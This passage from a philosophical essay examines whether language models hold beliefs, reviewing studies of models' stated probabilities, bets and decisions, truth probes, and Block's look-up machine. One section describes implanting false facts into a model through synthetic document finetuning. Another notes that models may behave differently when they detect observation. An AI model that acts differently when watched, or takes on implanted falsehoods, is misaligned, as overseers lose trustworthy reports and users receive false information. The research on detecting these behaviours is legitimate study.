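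Whether a system can be harmed depends less on its beliefs than on its desires and feelings. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, on one important view, to harm someone is to frustrate her desires, though a being may also need to be conscious to be harmed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents may have wellbeing even if they are not conscious, partly because most theories of belief and desire do not require experience. Anyone who thinks that only beings with feelings can be harmed will need only the last row of the table, since a rat may suffer from eating poisoned food without having any belief about it.

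## Do a language model's statements, choices and inferences express one belief?

Suppose a language model puts the chance that a powder is poisonous at 60 per cent. A user then offers it a bet that wins two points if the powder is poisonous and loses one point if it isn't. The model should accept, since the bet is worth taking whenever the chance is above one in three. Declining would be inconsistent with the probability it gave, but the model might still have a belief about the powder. People often give one probability when asked for a number and act on another when they have something to lose, and we don't usually conclude that they believe nothing.

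Smolin and Wilder therefore assume that each of a model's answers is a noisy sign of a hidden degree of belief, rather than the belief itself, much as each exam answer is a noisy sign of how well a student knows the subject. If a model has such a degree of belief about a case, a single number should largely predict its answers to many different questions about that case, which would not be possible if the answers were unrelated.

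### Sixteen questions about one case

Smolin and Wilder used three settings. In the first, the model reads a profile of a patient from a US health survey, with details such as age, body mass index and whether the patient reports high blood pressure, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The transcript includes only what one ordinary player could see, and the model judges whether a particular other player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about two versions of a social-science survey experiment and judges whether the first produced the higher average result.

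There were 500 cases in each setting, and the researchers put 16 separate questions to the model about each case.

| Kind of question | How many | Example from the kidney setting |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | How probable is it that the patient has the disease? |
| Choice among five levels | 2 | Is it very unlikely, somewhat unlikely, and so on? |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should the patient be screened? |
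| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20 per cent |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient is ill, lose 1 if not |

The last three examples present the same choice in different words. In each, saying yes is better if the probability of disease is above 20 per cent. In the other versions, the threshold is 5, 10 or 33.3 per cent.

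### The hidden number

For questions with a yes-or-no answer, Smolin and Wilder relate the model's choice to its degree of belief by this formula:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β logit(z)

Here a = 1 means the model says yes, for example by accepting the bet, and z is its degree of belief, between 0 and 1. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The values of α and β depend only on the question, and z depends only on the patient. α and β fix the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and the size of β determines how sharply the model's behaviour changes around that point.

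For the bet in the table, suppose α is 2.77 and β is 2. If z is 10 per cent, its logit is −2.20, and the right-hand side is 2.77 + 2 × (−2.20) = −1.63. This is the logit of about 16 per cent, so the model accepts the bet about one time in six. The last column shows a second model, for which α is 0.69 and β is 0.5.

| Degree of belief (z) | Chance of accepting when β = 2 | Chance of accepting when β = 0.5 |
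|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 94% | 67% |

Both models switch actions at 20 per cent, as the payoffs require, but the second model's degree of belief affects its actions much less.

Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. They also tie z to the probabilities the model reports. Without such restrictions, good predictions would prove nothing, because a single number with enough decimal places could encode any pattern of answers.

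*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions that must hold if an agent acts more or less sensibly on the probabilities it reports. First, the reports must include everything the agent knows that bears on its choice. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of disease. It screens 50 of them, of whom 20 are ill, but only 10 of the other 50 are ill. The model chose a sicker group to screen, so it must have used information about the patients that its reports left out. Second, the agent's choices must shift in the right direction as its reports change. An agent that reported and acted at random would meet the first condition, because its choices would contain no information about the patients, but it would fail the second.

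An observer usually can't infer someone's beliefs from her actions without knowing what she wants. Yamin and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their tests of language models on diagnostic tasks in four medical settings. The tests don't assume particular preferences, only that how much a model likes a result depends on what it does and whether the patient is ill, and on nothing else about the patient. The models' choices contained information that their reports lacked, but the difference was small for the strongest models.

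### How well one number predicts the answers

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They fitted α and β for each question on one set of cases. Then, for each new case, they estimated z from the model's three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the judgements from the decisions.

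They measured success partly by concordance, the proportion of pairs that the predictions put in the right order, where each pair has one patient the model chose to screen and one it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable improvement, which is some evidence that a single state underlies both what a capable model says and what it decides.

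These predictions still relied on earlier examples of each kind of decision. In a harder test, the researchers fitted the formula to two of the three ways of presenting the choice, such as thresholds and costs, and predicted the model's answers for the third. They did the same with the three settings, and then combined the two tests. To do this, they used a single α and β for all questions, and measured how far the model's degree of belief was above or below the dividing line that the instructions implied. For the most capable models, the predictions put almost all pairs in the right order and explained about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. An observer who had only seen how such a model acted on its judgements about patients and experiments could therefore predict fairly well how it would act on its judgements about werewolves. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate.

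Weaker models also treated equivalent choices differently, often needing a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same choice when the instructions stated a threshold. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models. For the best models, a single reported probability also gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success that the researchers got from all the other answers, so asking such a model reveals most of what it takes to be likely in cases like these.

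### One model, several lines of thought

The same model can reason about a case twice and reach different conclusions. To see how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write out their reasoning about 30 cases in each setting without having to give a probability. They collected five pieces of reasoning per case, then had the model continue from each piece five separate times to give a probability, which produced 25 answers per case.

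The piece of reasoning that an answer followed typically explained about half of the variation among answers to the same case. If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same piece would differ as much as answers that followed different pieces. The answers to one case may all be close together, so this result doesn't mean that half of what a model thinks about a patient depends on chance.

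In a second experiment, the researchers had the models answer all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers usually predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces, sometimes by a large margin. But answers that followed different pieces still predicted each other to some extent.

This gives some support to the suggestion that each conversation has its own beliefs, although shared training keeps those beliefs similar. It also makes it harder to say what a model believes about a powder, because developers can run thousands of copies at once, and two copies that have read the same label may disagree about the powder because they reasoned about it differently. Wilder also asks whether a model that can adopt several personas is one agent with beliefs beneath all of them, or a platform on which several agents can run.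 The branching experiments don't answer this, because the model was never asked to adopt a different persona.

### What single decisions leave out

Each of these questions has one unknown with two possible answers and requires one choice from the model. Smolin and Wilder describe such problems as a very limited subset of what people use language models for, and leave longer tasks to future work. The 16 questions don't test whether a model can keep acting on a belief over time. A woman who believes that a powder is poisonous, for example, may lock the jar away today, check the lock next week and warn a visitor next month.

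Each question also repeats the whole description of the case and tells the model to reason before it answers. The model may therefore work out the risk afresh 16 times and get much the same result. A simple program with a formula for kidney risk could answer with perfect consistency, since it would calculate the same probability each time and compare it with whatever threshold it was given. Few people would say that such a program believed the patient was ill. Its formula would be no use in a game of Werewolf, though, and a language model's wider range is one reason to take its results more seriously. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs.

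Another limitation is that Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases for which they could read all 16 answers. This particularly affects Llama 3.1 70B, one of the weaker models. They kept 63 per cent of its Werewolf cases, and its behaviour may have been less orderly in the cases they excluded. For the two GPT-5.6 models, they kept over 99 per cent of the cases in every setting.

### Models that bet against themselves

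Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much more conflict between what models say and what they do. They tested seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first used bets on a fair coin to check that the models understood betting. If a market puts the chance of heads at only 25 per cent, a bettor maximising expected winnings should put everything on heads. Every model except Gemma bet on the correct side each time, and GPT-4o and the two Gemini models also bet exactly the right amounts.

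The researchers then asked the models about future events, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence that an event would happen, and separately asked it to bet at the market's odds and in line with its beliefs. Someone who thinks an event is 60 per cent likely should bet against it if the market's odds imply 80 per cent. In every version of the test, each model's bets matched its confidence at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models' bets contradicted their confidence more than half the time.

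Even if seeing the market's odds changed a model's estimate, that wouldn't explain most bets on the wrong side. A model that moved from 60 to 70 per cent after seeing a price of 80 should still bet against the event. The models also mostly chose the same sides when the researchers gave them a different rule for valuing money, so the bets weren't random. Something fairly stable seems to have guided the bets, but the measures of confidence didn't capture it.

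In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that reliably gave the right answer. They were only moderately more likely to use it when their confidence was low, and sometimes did not use it even when their confidence was close to zero. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A sensible believer would defend the answers she was sure of and reconsider the others. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this better than the rest, while the Gemini models did no better than the much smaller open models.

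A model's calibration was only weakly related to its consistency. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. Across the experiments, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, compared with 0.51 between accuracy on the task and consistency. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure when models can decline to answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, a model should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent sure. The models' stated confidence was informative enough to support a good policy for when to answer, but they mostly failed to follow one and answered too often when the penalty for a wrong answer was high.

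Pal and colleagues offer two explanations. Their methods may not have measured the confidence on which the models act, or the models may have no fixed confidence to measure. They think both are probably part of the answer. In the experiment with the doubting user, the open models became more consistent when the prompt required them to state their confidence at the end of their first answer.

These findings conflict less with Smolin and Wilder's than they first appear to. The seven models are older than the strongest ones in the later study, where weaker models also did badly. The two studies also measure different things. Suppose a model reports chances of 40, 60 and 80 per cent for three powders, and accepts a two-to-one bet only on the third. Its bets follow the order of its reports, so concordance would be perfect. But it has turned down two bets that were favourable by its own figures,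 since a two-to-one bet is worth taking at any chance above one in three. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief of this sort, which affect everything they do but which they don't hold as probabilities. That seems a fair description of someone who finds one powder more suspicious than another without having a number in mind, but it is less persuasive for a model that would rather guess than use a reliable search tool when it has almost no confidence in its answer.

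### Do the probabilities fit together?

Even if a model's choices match its reports, the reports may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a powder a 20 per cent chance of being poisonous, and accepts that a test comes out positive for 90 per cent of poisons and 10 per cent of harmless powders. Of 100 such powders, 20 would be poisonous and 18 of those would test positive, along with 8 of the 80 harmless ones. Bayes' theorem requires the model to raise the probability to 18/26, or about 69 per cent, after a positive result.

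In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take account of evidence. Some produced almost exactly the updates that the theorem requires, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the model had learned. The rule of thumb often led to better results on the task, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities were wrong to begin with. If half of all such powders were poisonous, for example, the correct probability after a positive test would be 90 per cent, so a model that jumped from 20 to 90 per cent would reach the right answer through an inconsistent update. Like Yamin and colleagues' results, this suggests that a model may use more information than its stated probabilities contain.

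*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that a model's probabilities often broke elementary rules when they were collected in separate conversations. For example, the probabilities of all the possible answers to a question didn't always add up to 100 per cent. Within a single dialogue, the stronger models were mostly coherent. This fits the branching result, since answers from the same conversation share whatever the model has already written. But coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, and without a chance to reason, models didn't update accurately even on simple problems. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that the larger and more capable ones came closer to following the theorem.

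Such failures count against a model having a precise degree of belief, but much less against its having beliefs at all, because people's judgements also break the rules of probability. A person who got the test's arithmetic wrong would still believe that the powder was probably poisonous and would keep it out of the soup.

### How far does a new fact spread?

The studies so far test how a model judges a case it has just read about or an event it has to forecast. Another approach is to train a model to accept a new claim and see what else changes. In an early study from 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on statements about invented people, such as that a certain person had composed a certain piece of music. The models could name the piece when asked about the person, but couldn't name the person when asked about the piece. The researchers called this the "reversal curse".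 Anyone who learns that the powder in the blue jar is arsenic can also say which jar contains the arsenic, so what these models had learned was narrower than an ordinary belief. The same models could reverse a statement when it appeared in their prompt, and other researchers later reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text. The reversal curse therefore seems to depend heavily on how the training text presents a fact.

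Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models take in a false fact. Their running example is that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They used 24 such facts, which ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They tried to implant each one in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods:

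- Prompting. They had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions that presented the fact as true, and used the most effective one.
- Mechanistic editing. They altered the parts of the network that connect a subject, such as the best baking temperature, with a particular answer.
- Synthetic document finetuning. They trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

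Slocum and colleagues tested generality with tasks that involved the false fact only indirectly. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out responses too ambiguous to judge. Both prompting and training on documents affected all these tasks, except with the most absurd facts, while mechanistic editing mostly failed. A model trained on the false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Training on paraphrases of a single description spread the fact considerably less widely than training on varied documents.

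The prompted model did about as well as the trained one on the range-of-manifestations criterion. Their results differed when Slocum and colleagues challenged the fact. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. The prompted model often abandoned the fact. The model trained on documents usually kept it, and often tried to persuade its opponent, unless the fact was one of the absurd ones. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model built for extended reasoning, longer reasoning also made almost no difference.

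This exposes a gap in the criterion, because a wide range of manifestations can't by itself distinguish believing something from supposing it for the sake of argument. Someone who supposes that a powder is poisonous can plan a safe kitchen, predict how many people will fall ill and work out who must have lied about it. Her supposition combines with her beliefs and serves many aims, but she will drop it as soon as someone asks what she really thinks. The prompted models behaved the same way.

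*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to treat facts stated in its prompt as true. Each training document began with a special block stating a fact, which the rest of the document took for granted. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but under repeated challenge the model was still more likely to abandon a stated fact than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

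Firmness under pressure is an ambiguous sign, however. A believer should keep her view when someone merely contradicts her, but be willing to change it when she hears a good argument. In Slocum and colleagues' debates, the supposed fact was false and the opponent pointed out real contradictions. A model that held firm looks more like a dogmatist than an ideal believer, and Grace Helton would deny that a state no evidence could change is a belief. A more informative test would be to give the model good and bad arguments against the supposed fact and see whether it can tell them apart.

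Models also treated some of the implanted facts inconsistently. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar inconsistency inside the networks. An ordinary truth probe mostly classified the facts they had implanted by prompting or documents as true. They then trained stricter probes to detect implanted falsehoods in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. These detected most of the falsehoods, but none of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and only two of the five about plausible earlier events.

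### Which of Evans's variations do the tests cover?

In Evans's account, believers behave differently because they have different aims or background beliefs. The table compares these variations, and the wider inferences that Stich required, with the tests on language models.

| What varies | Example with the powder | Tests that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| How much a result matters | Throwing out good food becomes very expensive | Smolin and Wilder's costs and bets |
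| The task | Writing a recipe, or planning a store cupboard | Slocum and colleagues' practical tasks |
| The conclusion to be drawn | Estimating how many people will need hospital treatment | Slocum and colleagues' indirect questions |
| The direction of the aim | Killing rats instead of protecting a child | None |
| A background belief that changes what to do | Small doses build up tolerance | None |

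Evans relied most on the last two rows, because they can make two people with the same belief do opposite things. Smolin and Wilder change how much evidence a model should need before it acts, but never give it a reason to act the other way. In the Werewolf questions, for example, the model always plays someone who wants to eliminate werewolves. A werewolf who was equally sure that another player was a werewolf would vote to save him.

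Slocum and colleagues' model would be easy to test in this way. We could tell it that a particular oven runs 100 degrees hotter than its dial shows, then ask where to set the dial for a cake. If it believed that cakes bake at 450°F, it should answer 350°F. If it had only learned to write "450" in connection with cakes, it would write "450" again. We could also ask it what temperature a villain in a story should choose to ruin a cake by secretly setting the oven too low. If it held the belief, it should suggest a temperature such as 350°F, which ordinary cookbooks give as the right one.

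## Can behaviour settle the question, or must internal states be examined?

Even if a language model set the oven correctly and gave the villain the right temperature, we wouldn't know what had produced its answers. It might have one stored state that represents cakes as baking at 450°F, or hundreds of unconnected states that each handle a different question. In the second case, the model as a whole would behave like a believer, but none of its states would meet the range-of-manifestations criterion.

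### Thousands of mechanisms

Bennett imagines an animal whose behaviour fits the belief that a predator is near, however we vary the circumstances. We then discover that its brain contains thousands of interrelated mechanisms, each linking one input to one output, and that no single item is responsible for the whole pattern. Bennett asks what we should say about the animal in that case.

The answer depends on what we mean when we attribute a belief. If we mean that the animal is in some inner state, its behaviour was only evidence of that state, and it misled us. If we are describing a pattern in its behaviour, the animal has the belief, because the pattern is still there. Bennett leaves the problem unsolved. He is sometimes strongly inclined to go on attributing the belief, and asks "Why not?", but he admits that some of his own arguments assume an inner state. For example, he doubts that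 a calling animal could have a long list of separate wishes for its companions, which makes sense only if a simpler thought would be something inside the animal that made its task easier.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a more extreme case. Two people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so a huge team of programmers lists all those in which one party always replies sensibly and stores them in a machine. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

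Block writes about intelligence, but his machine is also a problem for behavioural criteria for belief. Unlike the gardening agent with a look-up table, it can cope with new information that comes up in conversation. If someone types that the jar contains arsenic, that small doses build up tolerance and that she wants to kill rats, the machine already has a suitable reply to exactly those sentences. Its answers will vary with any aim or background belief that Evans could mention. Block argues that programmers could in principle build a robot the same way, provided its senses could register only finitely many different inputs.

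A dispositionalist who leaves feelings out would have to say that such a robot has beliefs. Block disagrees because he thinks its performance merely echoes the programmers' intelligence. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence of his own brilliance. Block accepts that Martians with very different psychological mechanisms from ours could be intelligent. He claims only that this way of producing replies rules intelligence out.

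The echo argument is persuasive for the machine, because a programmer has already thought about every remark it will ever make. It doesn't apply to Bennett's animal, whose responses nobody worked out in advance. Someone who denies that the animal has a belief needs a different reason, such as the representationalist's view that a belief must be a single stored item.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of how it uses language, not because of its internal processes. Block himself considers one possible defect in its behaviour, that it couldn't discuss this morning's news. He replies that an intelligent person, like Robinson Crusoe, might also know nothing of recent events, and that the programmers could keep updating the machine.

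Such a machine is possible only in principle. If the person typing had just 1,000 possible remarks at each of ten turns, the programmers would need to write about 10³⁰ replies. A network with a trillion adjustable numbers could store only a tiny fraction of them. So when a real system responds sensibly to a very wide range of new situations, we can be confident that it isn't using a complete table. But it may still rely on a few hundred separate mechanisms, and we need a way to find out whether it does.

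### Abilities that come and go together

Wright describes Evans's proposal for counting the states behind a set of abilities. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, as in "John is bald", so there are 100 sentences. A speaker who understands them all might have 100 states, one for each sentence. Or she might have 20, one for each name and each predicate, and use two of them whenever she hears a sentence. In both cases she would say the same things about what the sentences mean.

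Suppose a language has 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. A speaker could have an internal state for each word or one for each sentence, and the difference would show in how she learned the language and how she lost it. If she has learned only the 19 sentences that contain "John" or "is bald", a state for each word would let her understand the other 81 without further teaching, while a state for each sentence would leave her unable to understand any of them. If an injury later makes her forget the name "John", she loses all ten sentences about John at once if she has a state for each word. With a state for each sentence, it would be a strange coincidence if exactly those ten disappeared together.

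Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the speaker's brain would settle the matter. Wright thinks this gives neurophysiology too much authority, because we would choose between accounts of the brain by seeing which one explained what speakers learn and lose together. He also points out that even if the evidence shows that a single state helps the speaker to understand every sentence about John, we need not describe that state as knowledge of what "John" means.

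We can apply Evans's test to the jar of powder. A woman who reads the label becomes able, all at once, to protect her child, kill rats and recognise that the soup is dangerous. If she finds out that the powder is only sugar, she stops doing all three. A rat taught ten ways to avoid a food through ten courses of punishment would learn them one at a time, and could lose them one at a time. Slocum and colleagues' models were more like the woman, because training them on documents about a false baking temperature affected how they handled many different tasks.

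Abilities can also disappear together for reasons that have nothing to do with belief. Someone who goes deaf no longer responds to spoken warnings about the powder or anything else. A change would show that she had lost a belief about the powder only if it affected everything she did because of that belief and little else. Even if a single state underlies the abilities, it may not be a belief, since Evans designed the test for tacit knowledge of language, which he did not count as belief.

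Some hypotheses predict exactly the same behaviour. Bennett gives the example of an animal that can count to three. It may lack the concept of four, or it may have the concept but be unable to use it except to compare groups of four with other groups. Similarly, a rat may merely avoid a food, or it may believe that the food is poisonous but have a mental block that stops it from using this belief for anything except avoidance. Bennett recommends the simpler description unless a theory of the animal's thinking gives us reason to expect both the extra ability and the block. Such a theory could draw on evidence from inside the animal.

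### A system trained on believers' words

Unlike rats, language models learn from text written by people, most of whom had beliefs, so a model may talk like a believer whether or not it is one.

Suppose we think it is 50 per cent likely that a mother rat believes a food is poisonous. If rats with this belief would keep their pups away from the food 60 per cent of the time, and other rats 3 per cent of the time, seeing her do so should raise our estimate to about 95 per cent. Now suppose a language model that believes arsenic is poisonous would produce the sentence "Arsenic is poisonous" 99 per cent of the time, and a model without the belief would produce it 98 per cent of the time because the sentence is common in its training text. This output should barely change our estimate of whether the model has the belief.

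Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that the better models become at mimicking human language, the more easily we overestimate how much they are like us. Words such as "knows" and "believes" make this worse. He recommends that we repeatedly remind ourselves how the systems work. In his view, a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because at a fundamental level it only predicts sequences.

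Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply, much as Goldstein and Levinstein do, that this confuses a system's goal with its way of achieving it. They draw a comparison with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but, as a by-product, left us able to track the truth about many things. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) takes a middle position. It finds little reason to take a model's claims about its own consciousness seriously, but holds that current models are surely more than "stochastic parrots", a well-known term for systems that stitch together word sequences from their training data.

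In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine the argument that we needn't attribute beliefs to a model because its training on human text explains what it does. They point out that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better, and that often the two don't compete. To predict the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is…", a model has to solve a small problem in logic, and it may have learned to reason because reasoning improved its predictions. The explanation by training also fits whatever the model says, and can't be used to predict which tasks the model will fail. They accept, however, that when a model describes having experiences, its training on people's descriptions of theirs is a plausible explanation that doesn't require the model to have any.

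This is a good reply to the general argument, but the exception for experience seems to apply to some factual statements too. A model could learn to write "arsenic is poisonous" the same way it learned to write "I feel happy", so we need behaviour that is harder to copy as evidence of belief.

### What imitation explains poorly

Evans's list of what a believer might do is less useful for a model than it was for the rat. In many novels and history books, people give poison to enemies, take small doses to build up tolerance, and keep it away from children. A model could therefore produce all these responses by following familiar stories.

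A test is more revealing when following a familiar text leads to the wrong answer. In an old riddle that Grzankowski and colleagues discuss, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is "my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even to a version in which the mother had died. They seem to have followed the well-known version and ignored the changed facts. But people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark.

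We can also use facts that nobody has written about. Suppose we tell a model that an invented spice makes people ill if they drink milk within an hour of eating it, but is otherwise harmless. While running a kitchen through software tools, the model learns that one guest had milk in her coffee at eight o'clock and that a dessert containing the spice is due at 8.40. It should serve her something else or make her wait until after nine, but serve the others on time. If we ask it to get rid of rats instead, it should put the spice out with milk. The model could not get both responses from a familiar story about the spice, so success would be much stronger evidence of belief than a correct statement about arsenic.

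Grzankowski and colleagues think it is unclear how novel a test needs to be. Changing the names in a well-known puzzle may not be enough. They also warn against reading too much into a single failure. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", largely because they receive the word in chunks of several letters. A person who had only heard the word might have similar difficulty, and we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't count.

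Even success with the spice wouldn't fully answer the worry that the model is only imitating a believer. To imitate a believer in a new situation, a model has to work out what a believer would do there, so it must use the information about the spice. But it might be using that information to write the part of a careful cook, and whether the belief would then be the model's or the cook's is a separate problem.

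### Four conditions for a belief inside the network

We can test a person's beliefs by offering her money for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore doubt that we can find stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone, and they suggest looking inside the model. Researchers can read and alter every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. Agents that work through software tools, however, now provide more behaviour to study than the models Herrmann and Levinstein had in mind.

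They propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way the network marks a claim as true or false and then uses that mark in generating text. To count as belief-like, the representation should meet four conditions, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly correct on matters where we would expect the model to be right | It marks "Arsenic is poisonous" as true |
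| Coherence | The marks are consistent across negations, combinations and rewordings | It marks "Arsenic is not poisonous" as false |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading the marks works across subjects | A method developed on poisons also works on cities |
| Use | The marks help to determine what the model writes | Changing the mark changes the model's advice about arsenic |

Although people have false beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because they want beliefs to explain why models do so well, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. The requirement applies only to well-settled questions. Once researchers have a method that works on these, they can use it to look for mistaken beliefs about other questions.

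A probe can meet one condition and fail another. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to classify sentences as true or false from a network's internal activity. The probes were accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but none of the sentences contained negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even though they had also trained the probes on some negated sentences. A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify one sentence in each such pair correctly, for an accuracy of 50 per cent, so the probes had not found a general representation of truth.

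Coherence isn't enough to identify a representation of truth either. Another group searched for representations that treat a sentence and its negation as opposites, but representations of many things other than truth would also do this, such as what most Westerners believe. There is also some evidence against uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark found cases where the pattern that distinguished true from false statements about cities was different for positive and negative sentences.

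To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers alter the representation and watch what the model does. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true, then changed the apparent internal representation of "true" to that of "false". If such changes systematically make a model's answers worse, the model was probably relying on those representations. This is harder to test in more complicated tasks, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's aims. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would use them very differently.

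We could turn this difficulty into a better test by combining it with Evans's. Suppose researchers found what looked like a model's belief that the powder in the blue jar is poisonous, and reversed it. A model protecting a child should stop locking the jar away, one killing rats should look for something else, and one checking recipes should accept a soup that contains the powder. Its general beliefs about arsenic should stay the same. This would be Evans's evidence from loss, with a deliberate change to the network instead of an injury. If only the recipe advice changed, the researchers would have found something much narrower than a belief.

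### Why a probe needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that research on the internals of networks can't identify beliefs unless studies of behaviour guide it. One of their examples is Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions. Their main objection to these conditions is that many states could meet all four without being beliefs.

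One such state is what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, treating something as settled for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. A cook who finds an unlabelled powder may think it is probably sugar and still treat it as poison when cooking for children. Her acceptance guides what she does, fits with her other thoughts and could concern any subject. Unlike belief, it depends on what is at stake. If we asked her to bet a penny on what the powder was, she would bet on sugar. To tell belief from acceptance, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence and see what changes. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are far too coarse to make this distinction, and that it isn't even clear what data could train a probe to do so.

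Slocum and colleagues' results support the use of behavioural tests. Challenging the models' false claims separated the prompted models from the trained ones, which an ordinary truth probe mostly failed to do.

Friedman and Duede also take an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the electric field they produce. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals applied across the whole body. When they watched the fish hunting, they realised that such broad signals were mainly for communication, and that prey produced narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a mechanism in the fish that filters them. Without observing the behaviour, they wouldn't have known what to look for.

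For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend treating conversation as the environment and varying it systematically. Researchers can change the model's training and standing instructions, the tools it can use, how much earlier conversation it can see and the kind of prompt. In one experiment they describe, Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on, for example, banning single-use plastics, and had them make a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the question or read about it, both their stated views and their choices had shifted significantly.

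Friedman and Duede observe that we can report this result without saying that the models believed anything. They think behavioural studies can answer many practical questions, such as when to trust a model, while leaving open whether it has mental states. They accept that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and that a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

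Their argument gives us good reason to study behaviour first, but it doesn't make internal evidence unnecessary. If two systems behaved alike in every conversation, and one of them worked like Block's machine, we couldn't find out which by talking to them. Internal evidence is also useful when a model behaves well only under observation, since researchers may be able to find what it is relying on. Friedman and Duede object to current probes, but a researcher who had already seen how a model's behaviour changed with the stakes would at least know what a better probe had to detect.

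### Whose belief would it be?

When a person says that a powder is poisonous, we know whose belief she is expressing. The same statement from a language model might express a belief held by the trained network, by the instance of the model in one conversation, or by a persona that the model adopts.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the network, the procedure that selects each word and the user interface as together forming a simulator, and calls the characters it produces "simulacra". On this account, it is inappropriate to ascribe beliefs to the dialogue agent itself, but a character can appear to have them if the role-play is convincing enough. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) notes that this way of speaking lets us use human terms for models "with a degree of impunity". We can say that a character thinks the powder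 is sugar, much as we say that Othello thinks Desdemona is unfaithful.

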